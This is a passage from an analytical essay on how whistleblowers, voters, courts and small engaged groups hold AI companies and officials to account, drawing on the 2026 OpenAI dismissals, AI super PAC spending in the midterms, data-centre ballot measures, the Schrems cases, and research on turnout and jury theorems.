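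These laws cover parts of a company that no outside tester can see, but they have two weaknesses as a way to detect problems. First, officials rely on reports written by the developer, which has a great deal to lose by being candid. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small compared with the value of a major model, and a scandal would hurt a developer that hid a problem only if somebody found out. Second, the reports go mainly to officials. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so the state may learn a good deal while journalists and campaigners learn very little. Secrecy can be sensible, for example to avoid revealing a security hole, but it leaves fewer independent people to notice that a report is incomplete.

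That makes employees unusually valuable, because they know about a skipped test before anyone else does and can tell whether their employer's report to the state is accurate. California's law forbids developers to retaliate against employees who work on these risks for disclosing a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate. In the EU, general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

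### How exposed the inside watchers are

An inside watcher is employed by the company she watches, and it can end her access in an afternoon. In October 2026 the public learned that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact.

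OpenAI said the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each had broken policy more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the safety recommendations in the researchers' letter. It did not say exactly what it thought each of them had done.

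The three give a different account. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that Korbak said the company gave him its reason only verbally, and that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni wrote that, on his exit call, OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak and colleagues say that Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems' behaviour monitorable, that senior people knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

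Wang said OpenAI gave a different reason in her case, which was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes. All three also deny leaking information to the press about a new OpenAI model that might be harder to monitor.

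The public evidence does not show who is right. The researchers have given much more detail, but they have an obvious interest in how the story looks, and a company may have legitimate reasons not to discuss former employees in public. Almost any employer would want to know why someone had opened an executive's email, whatever her views on safety. Of the three cases, Korbak's should worry outsiders most. Talking to the evaluators was his job, and the letter says that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along. Even if he did break a rule, his former colleagues cannot tell what the rule was. A careful employee in that position will probably tell the next evaluator less than the rules allow.

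Small changes in how willing insiders are to speak could have large effects on what everyone else learns. Suppose twenty employees know about a fault, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 88 percent. If seeing colleagues leave with a security guard cuts each person's chance to 2 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 33 percent. Nobody has measured how the dismissals affected OpenAI's remaining staff, and the claim that they frightened people comes from the three who lost their jobs. Still, a dismissed employee loses a career and a good deal of money, while the benefits of speaking up go almost entirely to other people.

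However, some AI company employees do speak up despite their employers' power over them. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter calling for a slower pace of development, and Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among them. Signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than reporting a particular fault alone. NPR also reports that the attack contributed to the resignation of a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, whose dire warnings then caught the attention of lawmakers. By Lupia and McCubbins's reasoning, resigning makes a warning more credible, because few people would give up a job for a claim they did not believe. Unfortunately, a watcher who resigns can no longer see what the company does next.

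Whistleblower law gives limited help in a dispute like the one at OpenAI. California's law protects employees who take concerns to recipients such as the attorney general or certain people inside the company, but not those who go only to journalists or to private evaluators such as METR, even if the evaluator is better able to understand the concern. Legislators could extend that protection to reports made to approved evaluators. Companies could also write down what their staff may tell evaluators, as the three researchers asked OpenAI to do. Clear rules would protect trade secrets as well as employees, so OpenAI would have reason to adopt them even if its account of the dismissals is correct.

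## What makes officials and companies respond to a minority

An employee with full legal protection can report a skipped safety test and still see nothing happen, because the official who reads her report may agree with it but decide that acting on it would be more trouble than it is worth. A warning works only if ignoring it would cause trouble for those who receive it, and an engaged minority can rarely cause much trouble by itself. Officials may respond, however, if they believe the warning might rouse voters. The minority can also go to court, where a judge can order a company or a government to change its conduct even if few people care about the issue.

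### Voters who are not yet paying attention

In 1961 the political scientist V. O. Key described latent opinion, meaning views that people do not yet hold but might form if given a reason. He thought politicians worried about these more than about views people already expressed. A legislator can look up polls on an issue that everyone is discussing, but she has to guess how voters would react if an opponent's television advert publicised her quiet favour to an AI company before the next election.

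R. Douglas Arnold argued in 1990 that before a vote, a member of the US Congress considers the groups following the bill, but also what everyone else might come to want and whether they would hold her vote against her. Voters can blame her for a harm only if they notice it, connect it to something the government did, and see that she had a part in it, for example through a recorded vote. Most people will not work this out unaided, so a challenger, a journalist or a campaign group has to explain it to them. Even a group too small to vote a legislator out can explain to many other voters why they should.

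Suppose an alarm has a chance *q* of rousing voters, that she would then lose *L* percentage points of the vote, and that ignoring the alarm is worth *B* points to her, perhaps through donations from the company. She will act on the alarm if

*q* × *L* > *B*

If *L* is 5 points and *B* is half a point, the official yields once *q* exceeds 10 percent. She may therefore yield even though she thinks the public probably wouldn't have noticed.

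Arnold's argument also shows how she could lower *q* without doing anything about AI. Suppose voters have a 50 percent chance of noticing the harm, a 50 percent chance of then blaming the government, and a 50 percent chance of then connecting it to her. That makes *q* 12.5 percent, and she yields. If party leaders bury the measure in a thousand-page budget bill, the chance that voters connect the harm to her might fall to 25 percent. Then *q* is about 6 percent, and she can safely ignore the alarm. Arnold describes leaders doing this deliberately, by bundling measures, avoiding recorded votes, or leaving the unpopular decision to an agency. The minority can raise *q* by publishing who voted for what, which takes only a few people.

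The other two quantities vary too. Losing five points would frighten someone in a close race, but not someone who won her last election by thirty. If donors offer support worth a full point, *q* has to exceed 20 percent before she will act. If people have concluded that speaking up is useless, *q* is close to zero and this kind of leverage nearly disappears. With *q* at 1 percent, the scandal would have to lose her more than 50 points to outweigh even half a point of donor support. A government that no longer needed its citizens' votes, taxes or labour would have little to fear from them, even if they were furious.

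Officials act on what they believe *q* to be, and they can be wrong. For example, few senior congressional staff expected AI to be an issue in the midterms. Staff who think voters don't care about an issue will advise officials to ignore warnings about it, so part of the minority's work is persuading staff that voters could start to care.

### What attention changes

Latent opinion is hard to study because when it works, the legislator behaves well and there is no scandal to observe. In 2010 James Snyder and David Strömberg found a way to test a closely related claim, that press coverage makes legislators work harder. American newspapers write about the places where they sell copies, and congressional district boundaries often cut across those places. A paper has much more reason to cover a representative if nearly all its readers live in her district than if they are spread across six. Some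 representatives therefore get more coverage than others for reasons that have little to do with how good they are.

Where the fit was poor, newspapers covered the representative less and residents were less likely to know the representative's name. These representatives also testified at fewer congressional hearings and broke with their party less often, and their areas received less federal spending. This is fairly strong evidence that being watched changes what politicians do, but weaker evidence about oversight of an industry. Much of the extra effort by representatives who were covered more went into winning benefits for their districts, which might include a data centre.

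In a 2011 book on business influence and what he called quiet politics, Pepper Culpepper compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Managers care a great deal about these rules, while almost no voters do, because a takeover can cost managers their jobs. Culpepper found that all four countries ended up with roughly the rules that organised managers wanted, whichever party was in power. Managers had expertise that legislators and reporters lacked, and informal working groups, with business well represented, settled much of the detail. Managers' expertise counted for less on executive pay, where ordinary people had strong feelings and politicians therefore had something to gain from a fight.

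Rules about which AI models need outside testing resemble corporate takeover rules. Both are technical, the companies know the most about them, and hardly anyone else pays attention. Culpepper's cases suggest that an engaged minority will usually lose contests over such rules unless it can draw public attention to them. It cannot do this for every rule at once, because voters follow only a few issues at a time.

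### AI money in the 2026 midterms

By the autumn of 2026, some AI issues were getting a lot of public attention. The AI industry's super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the midterm elections, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Some headlines give a figure of $250 million, but that includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry, according to Molly White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

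AI industry money funds both supporters and opponents of stricter regulation. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. Its main funders are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

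White, who tracks this spending, argued in June that much of it was meant to send a message to other candidates who might take a position on regulation, as Michigan Public reported in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Such a threat raises *B* for every legislator who hears about it, including those the super PAC never spends money on.

The main example was a Democratic primary in New York City that month. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Stan notes in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. A nervous legislator might take the result as a warning, but the side favouring regulation spent nearly twice as much as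 its opponents, who still did not get a nominee critical of regulation.

Spending dropped after that. The two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, but by late October only 5 percent of direct AI spending had gone to contested general-election races, Sledge found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Leading the Future finished with over $20 million in the bank. Both networks' adverts largely avoided mentioning AI, according to Curi's *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026). Culpepper might expect this from a group that knows its cause is unpopular and wants to send legislators a message without voters noticing.

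White found that AI and crypto super PACs were undefeated in safe seats, where their candidates were always going to win. Donations there may buy gratitude, but they aren't evidence of what voters will accept. The super PACs did much worse in competitive races. The table leaves out crypto money and covers eleven races described by Sataua or by White in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). It includes candidates who got the money only in their primaries, as well as Manny Rutinel, whom Public First helped by spending against his opponent.

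| AI group | Won in November | Lost in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (light regulation) | Moskowitz (Democrat, Florida) | Graham (Republican, South Carolina); Flint (Republican, Montana); Buckhout (Republican, North Carolina) |
| Public First (stronger safeguards) | Rutinel (Democrat, Colorado); Ricketts (Republican, Nebraska) | Singer (Republican, Florida); Marques (Republican, Alabama) |
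| Alliance for a Better Future (a conservative AI group) | None | Rogers (Republican, Michigan); Collins (Republican, Maine); Hinson (Republican, Iowa); Marshall (Republican, Kansas) |

The most expensive of these defeats was in South Carolina, where two super PACs spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her by 51.1 to 46.7 percent.

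A candidate's party predicts almost every result in the table and the sponsor's opinion of AI predicts very little, so the table doesn't support the conclusion that voters punished the AI industry. Nine of the ten Republicans lost, including two helped by the network that wants *more* regulation, and both Democrats won. Democrats did extremely well overall, gaining at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026).

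Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated had records it rated as favourable to AI. This would be stronger evidence if a smaller share of the surviving House Republicans had the same rating, but the article does not give that share. If it was also close to nine in ten, the defeats would reflect a vote against Republicans in general rather than against their records on AI.

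The industry's reading of the midterms relies on the same point. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said, "Let's not confuse an anti-Trump wave with an anti-tech mandate." Landymore's *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* (2026) quotes him with scorn, but he is probably right about the wave. He also notes that Democratic candidates for governor who opposed data-centre bans won more often than those who supported them. That argument is weaker, because candidates in comfortable races may have had less need to promise a ban.

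The super PACs' strategy still fails, because it depended on lawmakers' fear of their money. White makes the same point about crypto, whose leverage in Congress comes largely from lawmakers' belief that its money wins elections. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A legislator in a close seat now knows that the money may not win her the election and that her opponent can use it against her, so the industry's support is worth less to her than it was in June.

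The election results may help the engaged minority even if AI did not affect them. A party that controls Congress controls its committees, which can demand documents that companies would not volunteer. The Democratic senator Ed Markey said technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", as Stanciuc reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). For watchers whose main problem is getting evidence, that power could matter more than any single race.

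### What the fight over data centres achieved

The local ballot measures are much better evidence than the congressional races, because people were voting on data centres rather than choosing between parties. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio communities that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, roughly what 20,000 American homes use, and five that banned all data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that several of the Ohio measures passed with 70 percent or more of the vote.

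Such votes often take place in towns where a project has already angered people, so 40 victories out of 41 surely overstates national opposition. Still, in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

A small group did a lot of the organising. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots movement, backed charter restrictions in ten cities and villages and won all ten. This fits Arnold's account, in which a few people make the case and a majority that had not thought much about the issue supplies the votes. But pressure also came from party campaigns. Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on adverts against data centres, more than the AI super PACs spent in total.

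Some politicians changed position before anyone had voted, which is the effect Key had in mind. The columnist S. E. Cupp gives two examples in *Trump on wrong side of AI issue*. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, promoted data centres in February and signed an order restraining them a few months later. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had welcomed a $40 billion investment from Google, then paused approvals for about 1,800 projects. Abbott still lost to an opponent who had called for a moratorium. Companies also responded to public pressure, and developers in Utah cut a project from 40,000 acres to roughly 20,000 after a backlash.

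Georgians used an elected body with direct power over the matter, the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity companies. Democrats took two of its five seats in 2025, when data centres' effect on bills had become a major issue, and a third in November 2026, which gave them control.

AI companies need sites for their data centers, so refusing them one hinders them in a way that a petition does not. But a developer turned away by one Ohio village can try the next county. A state is harder to avoid, especially Texas, which has about a quarter of the country's planned data center capacity.

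Higher levels of government can also take the decision away from cities. In November 2014, 59 percent of voters in Denton, Texas, backed a ban on hydraulic fracturing within the city. Six months later the state enacted a law forbidding such bans, and Denton repealed its own. A legislature that strongly wanted data centres could try to stop cities from banning them in the same way.

In Washington, politicians have targeted environmental review and state AI laws. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews and federal permits for large data centres and make federal land available for them. The House of Representatives had voted in the spring to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, but in December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Leading the Future's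 national standard would override them by statute.

Overrides move a decision away from places where a small group can put together a majority, but they carry political risk. A legislator who cancels a ban that 70 percent of a town voted for has to do so under her own name, which makes the harm very easy to trace to her.

### How one complainant ended two international agreements

Courts can help people who have no prospect of winning a majority anywhere. In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection regulator about Facebook, which has its European headquarters in Dublin. EU law allowed companies to send personal data abroad only if it would be adequately protected there. The European Commission had decided in 2000 that American companies met this standard if they signed up to the Safe Harbour principles. Schrems argued that signing up did not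 adequately protect the data, because Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had just revealed how much of it American agencies could collect.

The regulator refused to investigate, saying the Commission had already settled the question. Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court, which asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, for a ruling. In October 2015 the Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbour decision, on which more than 4,000 companies relied. It also held that national regulators must examine complaints like his, whatever the Commission has decided.

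The EU and the United States agreed on a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. Schrems revised his complaint because Facebook was by then relying on standard contract terms for its data transfers, and the case went back to the Court of Justice. In July 2020 the judges struck down Privacy Shield as well. They found that American law allowed more surveillance than was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge it. They let the standard contracts stand, but only where the data would be protected in practice.

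Very few Europeans could have explained either agreement, and politicians had little to fear from them on the subject. In the terms used above, *q* was about zero. This did not affect the outcome, because the judges did not have to consider how many people agreed with Schrems.

Schrems needed more than persistence. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects privacy and personal data, so the judges could test the Commission's decision against a higher law. He had standing because he used Facebook and his own data was sent to the United States, and he did not have to prove that anyone had misused it. The court was independent enough to embarrass the Commission and the American government in one judgment and again in a later one. He also needed documents from an insider, Edward Snowden, who has lived in Russia since 2013 to avoid prosecution. Without them, the complaint would have rested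 on little more than suspicion.

The practical results came more slowly and were more modest than the judgments. In May 2023, almost ten years after the first complaint, the Irish regulator fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop the transfers. Two months later the Commission approved a third agreement, so the transfers continued. The United States had made real concessions to get it, including new limits on surveillance and a special court to hear Europeans' complaints. But these rest on an executive order, which a president can revoke. A lower EU court upheld the third agreement in September 2025, and the French legislator who had challenged it appealed.

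Schrems was extremely successful at sanction but only moderately successful at correction. In 2017 he made the method less dependent on one persistent person by founding noyb, a non-profit funded largely by its members. EU data protection law lets people authorise such a body to complain on their behalf, and even people who have never read a privacy policy can benefit from noyb's work.

### Whether AI law gives anyone the same power

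The EU's AI Act gives a campaigner like Schrems weaker rights than data protection law does. Anyone who believes somebody has broken the Act can complain to a national authority. But the Act does not spell out a right to take that authority to court for ignoring the complaint. Data protection law does, and Schrems won his first case by challenging a refusal to investigate. National law may fill some of this gap. For general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's, the Act gives a formal right of complaint only to businesses that build products on them. A panel of independent scientists can also send alerts to the AI Office. An ordinary citizen who thought a developer had skipped its safety tests could write to the Office but could not use the Act to make it answer.

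Other parts of the Act give people more power. They can demand an explanation of certain important decisions made about them using high-risk AI systems, including some about jobs or credit. Approved consumer organisations can also bring collective lawsuits over breaches that harm consumers. These lawsuits are probably closest to noyb's method, since the organisation can act for thousands of people who have never heard of the case.

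In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks the state's law on advanced AI models. A researcher who proves that a company has ignored its own published safety framework can give the proof to the attorney general but can't force the office to act on it.

Anyone who sues in American federal court without such a statute must also show a concrete injury. In a 2021 case against the credit bureau TransUnion, the company had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them seek damages because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because they had faced only the risk that TransUnion would send theirs. A skipped safety test imposes a similar risk on everybody, and perhaps nobody can yet show an injury of their own.

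Plaintiffs who have been injured can move even the largest AI companies when the law sets high damages for the injury. In 2024 three authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded pirated copies of books while building its models. American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully copies, and the case came to cover about 480,000 works, so damages could in theory have reached about $72 billion. Even a one-in-forty chance of paying that much meant an expected cost of $1.8 billion. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files.

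Legislators yield to an alarm for the same reason, except that here a judge took the place of the voters and only three people were needed to start it. But the authors had this leverage because Congress had given them a property right and set damages for violating it. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was legal, so the settlement changed how Anthropic gets its books but did not affect how it tests its models. Neither California's law on advanced AI nor New York's gives members of the public a comparable claim when a developer breaks a safety promise.

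## Whose interests are served when few people take part

The authors who sued Anthropic did not ask for better safety tests. They had no reason to, since skipped tests had not harmed them. An engaged minority with power over a company will generally use that power to get what it wants, and everyone else benefits only as far as they want the same thing. On some questions they do want the same thing, and a few well-informed people may then decide as well as the whole country would. Some good mathematics supports this.

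### When a few people decide as well as everyone

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet studied groups that choose by majority vote between two options, one of which is right. His theorem is the first and simplest of those described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. It assumes that each member is more likely to be right than wrong and that members' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and is almost certain to be right in a very large group.

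People usually cite the theorem as a reason to let everyone vote, but it also supports small groups whose members know more. If 101 people are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time. A group of 10,001 people who are each right 51 percent of the time does no better. The majority's accuracy depends roughly on each member's advantage over a coin toss multiplied by the square root of the number of members. Members of the larger group have a tenth of the advantage (1 percentage point instead of 10), so the group needs about a hundred times as many people to be as accurate.

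If the two groups vote together, their majority is right nearly 99 percent of the time, so including the 10,001 helps a little. But if the 10,001 know nothing about the question and vote at random, the combined majority is right just 58 percent of the time. Converse thought most Americans answered at random when surveys asked them about government and private enterprise. Among 10,001 random votes, one side will often lead by a hundred or so, while the 101 informed voters typically give the right side a lead of only 20. If a misleading advertising campaign has left each of the 10,001 with a 49 percent chance of being right, the combined majority is right only about 4 percent of the time. On a question like this, the informed minority would be right far more often if no one else voted.

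### Why an uninformed voter may do better to abstain

In the 1994 Illinois elections, 3.1 million people voted for governor, but only 2.1 million voted on an amendment to the state constitution, even though it came first on the ballot. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) offers an explanation in which voters who leave such a question blank are behaving sensibly.

In a simple version of their example, five people vote on whether to keep the status quo or adopt an alternative. All five want the alternative if it is cheap and the status quo if it is expensive. One of them knows the cost. The other four know only that there is a 90 percent chance it is high.

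If the four vote according to what they know, they choose the status quo and outvote the fifth. The group is then wrong whenever the alternative is cheap, which is 10 percent of the time. If the four abstain, the fifth decides alone and is always right.

Now suppose that three of them abstain and the fourth considers voting for the status quo, which she correctly believes is 90 percent likely to be the better option. If the cost is high, her vote changes nothing, because the informed voter has already chosen the status quo. If the cost is low, her vote produces a tie, and a coin toss then gives the wrong result half the time. Her vote therefore adds a 5 percent chance of a mistake and has no benefit. Voting for the alternative would add a 45 percent chance of a mistake.

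An uninformed voter's ballot matters only when it cancels the vote of someone who knows better. She should therefore abstain, even if voting is no burden to her, and leave the decision to the informed voter. Feddersen and Pesendorfer called this the swing voter's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder for an oil lease has probably overestimated its value.

Their full model also includes partisans, who vote the same way whatever the facts. If one side has more partisans, some of the uninformed should vote for the other side instead of abstaining, to cancel the extra partisans and leave the decision to the informed. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that if everyone votes strategically in this way, a large election almost always produces the winner that a fully informed electorate would have chosen.

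This asks a lot of ordinary voters, but students in a laboratory managed it fairly well. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005) put 56 Princeton students in groups of seven. Each group had to work out which of two jars the experimenters had picked. Both jars held six white balls, but one also held two red balls and the other two yellow. Each student privately drew one ball from the picked jar, and so had a one-in-four chance of learning the answer. The students then voted for a jar or abstained. Everyone in the group earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong.

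Students who drew a coloured ball always voted correctly. Those who drew a white ball abstained 91 percent of the time when the two jars were equally likely, and 73 percent of the time when one jar was slightly more likely, at five in nine. In the second case, they voted for the likelier jar about 20 percent of the time, which in theory was a mistake.

The experimenters then simulated partisans by having a computer vote for the first jar in every round. When the jars were equally likely, uninformed students voted for the second jar 43 percent of the time if the computer cast two votes, and 77 percent of the time if it cast four. The theory predicted 36 and 76 percent. Many students voted for the second jar even when they knew the first was more likely, which is hard to explain unless they were trying to offset the computer.

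The experiment tested the theory under unusually favorable conditions. The students had passed a quiz on the rules. They knew that informed members were never wrong and would earn the same 80 cents, and exactly how many votes the computer would cast. Someone who leaves AI policy to the experts would have to guess who the experts are, what they want, and which way the lobbyists among them lean.

Some evidence suggests that real voters think along similar lines. McMurray (2025), in *Do Voters Trust Other Voters?*, used surveys from 19 American presidential election years between 1948 and 2020, in which interviewers rated how much each person seemed to know about politics. Of two equally informed people, the one whose fellow voters knew more was less likely to vote. When an extra tenth of the voters around a person were well informed rather than poorly informed, that person's chance of voting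 was about 3 percentage points lower. McMurray concludes that people seem to trust well-informed voters to share their goals. The correlation could have other causes, but it is consistent with the attitude of the contented members of the latent public, who assume that somebody competent is dealing with AI. Trust in the well informed would also help explain why almost half of Americans chose independent experts when Navigator asked whom they would trust to regulate AI.

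### What the argument takes for granted

The students could safely leave the decision to others because they all earned money for the same answer. Jury theorems similarly assume that one of the two options is objectively correct, as Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems*. A vote on whether households or technology companies should pay for new power lines may have no answer that is correct for everybody.

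Kim and Fey (2005) studied a model like Feddersen and Pesendorfer's in which some voters want the opposite of what others want. In some cases the minority's preferred candidate is almost sure to win, and up to two-thirds of the electorate can end up dissatisfied. Uninformed voters who abstain in such an election may be leaving the decision to better-informed people who want something else.

The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem without it, in which large groups still make mistakes but do better than small ones. Suppose an influential study has a 10 percent chance of misleading nearly all of the 101 informed voters. Their majority would be right about 88 percent of the time instead of 98, and adding more voters who read the same study could not raise that above about 90 percent.

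Shared mistakes are a particular problem in technical subjects. People who want to understand AI tend to learn from the same few experts, which makes each of them more competent but also makes their mistakes more alike. A minority of specialists could be right far more often than the average citizen and still make the same mistake, and nobody outside the group would have followed the subject closely enough to notice.

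### What low turnout did to American schools

Americans elect some school boards on the same day as presidents or governors, and others on days when little else is on the ballot. Far fewer people vote on those other days, but teachers have a good reason to vote on any day because the board sets their pay. Most taxpayers would presumably rather pay less for the same teaching, so their interests conflict with those of teachers on pay.

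Anzia (2011), in *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups*, argued that holding elections on days when few people vote helps whichever group is best organised, which in school elections is usually the teachers' union. The group's members make up a larger share of a small turnout. The supporters it brings to the polls also count for more, since 500 extra votes are 5 percent of the total if 10,000 people vote but only 1.25 percent if 40,000 do.

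Anzia compared 672 school districts in eight states where election days varied. Districts that voted on low-turnout days paid new teachers 1.5 percent more than other districts, and teachers with a master's degree and ten years' experience 3.8 percent more. Teachers at the top of the pay scale earned 4.2 percent more, which in California came to about $3,000 a year. Anzia controlled for district size, wealth and several other factors, but her measure of union strength was crude, so strong unions might have won both the low-turnout election days and the higher pay.

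A 2006 Texas law provided a better test, because it required roughly one in five districts there to start electing their school boards on national election days. *The Election Timing Effect* (Anzia, 2012) found that those districts then gave their teachers significantly smaller raises. Because the districts had not chosen to move, the smaller raises are much harder to attribute to the strength of their unions.

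A 1986 change in California law let districts move their elections from odd to even years, and about two-thirds had done so by 2006. Gersen and Berry (2010), in *Voters, Non-voters, and the Implications of Election Timing for Public Policy*, found that average turnout was 13 percent of adults in odd years and 33 percent in even years. After allowing for other differences they could measure between the districts, they found that teachers earned 3.4 percent less where elections were in even years. The gap shrank to about 2 percent, or roughly $1,000 a year, when they also took into account what each district had paid in 1987, before any of them moved. Anzia's first estimates may therefore be somewhat too high as well.

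Gersen and Berry also checked whether the small electorate had been serving everyone. Parents and teachers probably know more about local schools than people who come out to vote for a president. If that knowledge had led to better school boards, test scores should have dropped when the presidential voters took part too. Scores did not reliably rise or fall, although only 12 districts moved their elections during the years with available scores. Gersen and Berry conclude that policy would change if everyone voted, "but not radically".

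This is somewhat reassuring, because a change of about 2 percent in teachers' pay when turnout more than doubled is little evidence that the union had been running the schools for its own benefit. But unions can bargain for more than pay, and the researchers note that small effects could add up across the many other local bodies that Americans elect on days without major elections.

In the largest study, *Election Timing, Electorate Composition, and Policy Outcomes*, Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz examined more than 10,000 local votes on school taxes and on borrowing for school buildings. They compared votes in the same district on different dates and found that in three states out of four, voters were less willing to fund schools when turnout was low. This is the opposite of what we would expect if low turnout helped school employees, since most of a school's running costs are wages. The table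 compares presidential elections with special elections, which fall outside the regular calendar and draw the fewest voters.

| State | Voters 65 or older, presidential | Voters 65 or older, special | Chance of passing, presidential | Chance of passing, special |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 37 percent | 52 percent | 87 percent | 71 percent |
| Ohio | 35 percent | 43 percent | 62 percent | 52 percent |
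| Wisconsin | 36 percent | 44 percent | 78 percent | 60 percent |
| Texas | 39 percent | 55 percent | 70 percent | 85 percent |

Low turnout mainly increased the influence of older people. School employees could seldom have decided the result, because they rarely made up more than a tenth of voters, even in special elections, and the average measure passed or failed by at least 8 percentage points. Older voters are less likely to have children at school, and many live on fixed incomes, so we would expect them to resist school taxes. Texas is probably the exception because it freezes homeowners' school taxes when they turn 65, so older Texans can benefit from the higher house prices that good schools bring while younger people pay for the schools. The pass rates are only suggestive, since districts choose when to hold a vote and may save difficult measures for particular dates, but the change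 in who votes is well established.

Teachers earn more where turnout is low, which is puzzling if they cast so few of the votes. Kogan and colleagues suggest that older voters may watch the school board less closely, which would let the union influence it, or may rely on the union's endorsements because they know little about the schools. So the people who benefit from low turnout may not be the ones who cast most of the votes.

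Politicians also find it hard to predict who will benefit. In California, Democrats passed a law moving some local elections to high-turnout days without a single Republican vote. In Iowa, all Republican legislators supported a similar law for school elections, while 70 percent of Democratic legislators opposed it, as Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz note in *Off-Cycle and Over-the-Hill*. At least one of these four groups of legislators probably misjudged its interests.

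### What changes when everyone has to vote

Compulsory voting brings in people who would otherwise never vote. Australian states adopted it at different times between 1914 and 1941, so Fowler (2013) could compare states that had it with states that did not yet in *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout*. Before compulsory voting, wealthy Australians voted much more than working-class ones. The change increased turnout by 24 percent, according to Fowler's summary on the politics site Good Authority, and the Labor Party gained from it. Fowler concludes that democracies with voluntary voting "do not represent the preferences of all citizens".

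Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid (2016), in *Does compulsory voting increase support for leftist policy?*, studied a Swiss law that fined people who didn't vote. The law raised support for left-wing positions in referendums by up to 20 percentage points. They attribute the increase to higher turnout among people on low incomes.

Austria is a counterexample. Its nine states also changed their compulsory voting rules at different times, and weakly enforced fines for not voting raised turnout by about 10 percentage points. *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending* (Hoffman, León and Lombardi, 2017) found no evidence that the higher turnout affected election results or what governments spent money on. The extra voters tended to have no party, little interest in politics and little information about it.

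The difference may depend on who had been missing. Working-class Australians had a clear economic interest and a party that represented it, so their absence had skewed the results. The missing Austrians seem to have had less definite views, and their votes roughly cancelled out. By the same reasoning, low participation would matter little to AI policy if the absent people had no particular stake in it, but a good deal if most of them had jobs or benefits that depended on it.

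### Who speaks at planning meetings

Speaking at a public meeting takes more effort than voting, and it attracts a narrower group. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, recorded thousands of public comments on new housing from the minutes of planning and zoning meetings, then looked the speakers up in voter records. Speakers were more likely than other residents to be older, male, homeowners and long-standing residents, and they opposed new housing far more than the general public did. People who would have lived in the new homes often lived elsewhere and had no say.

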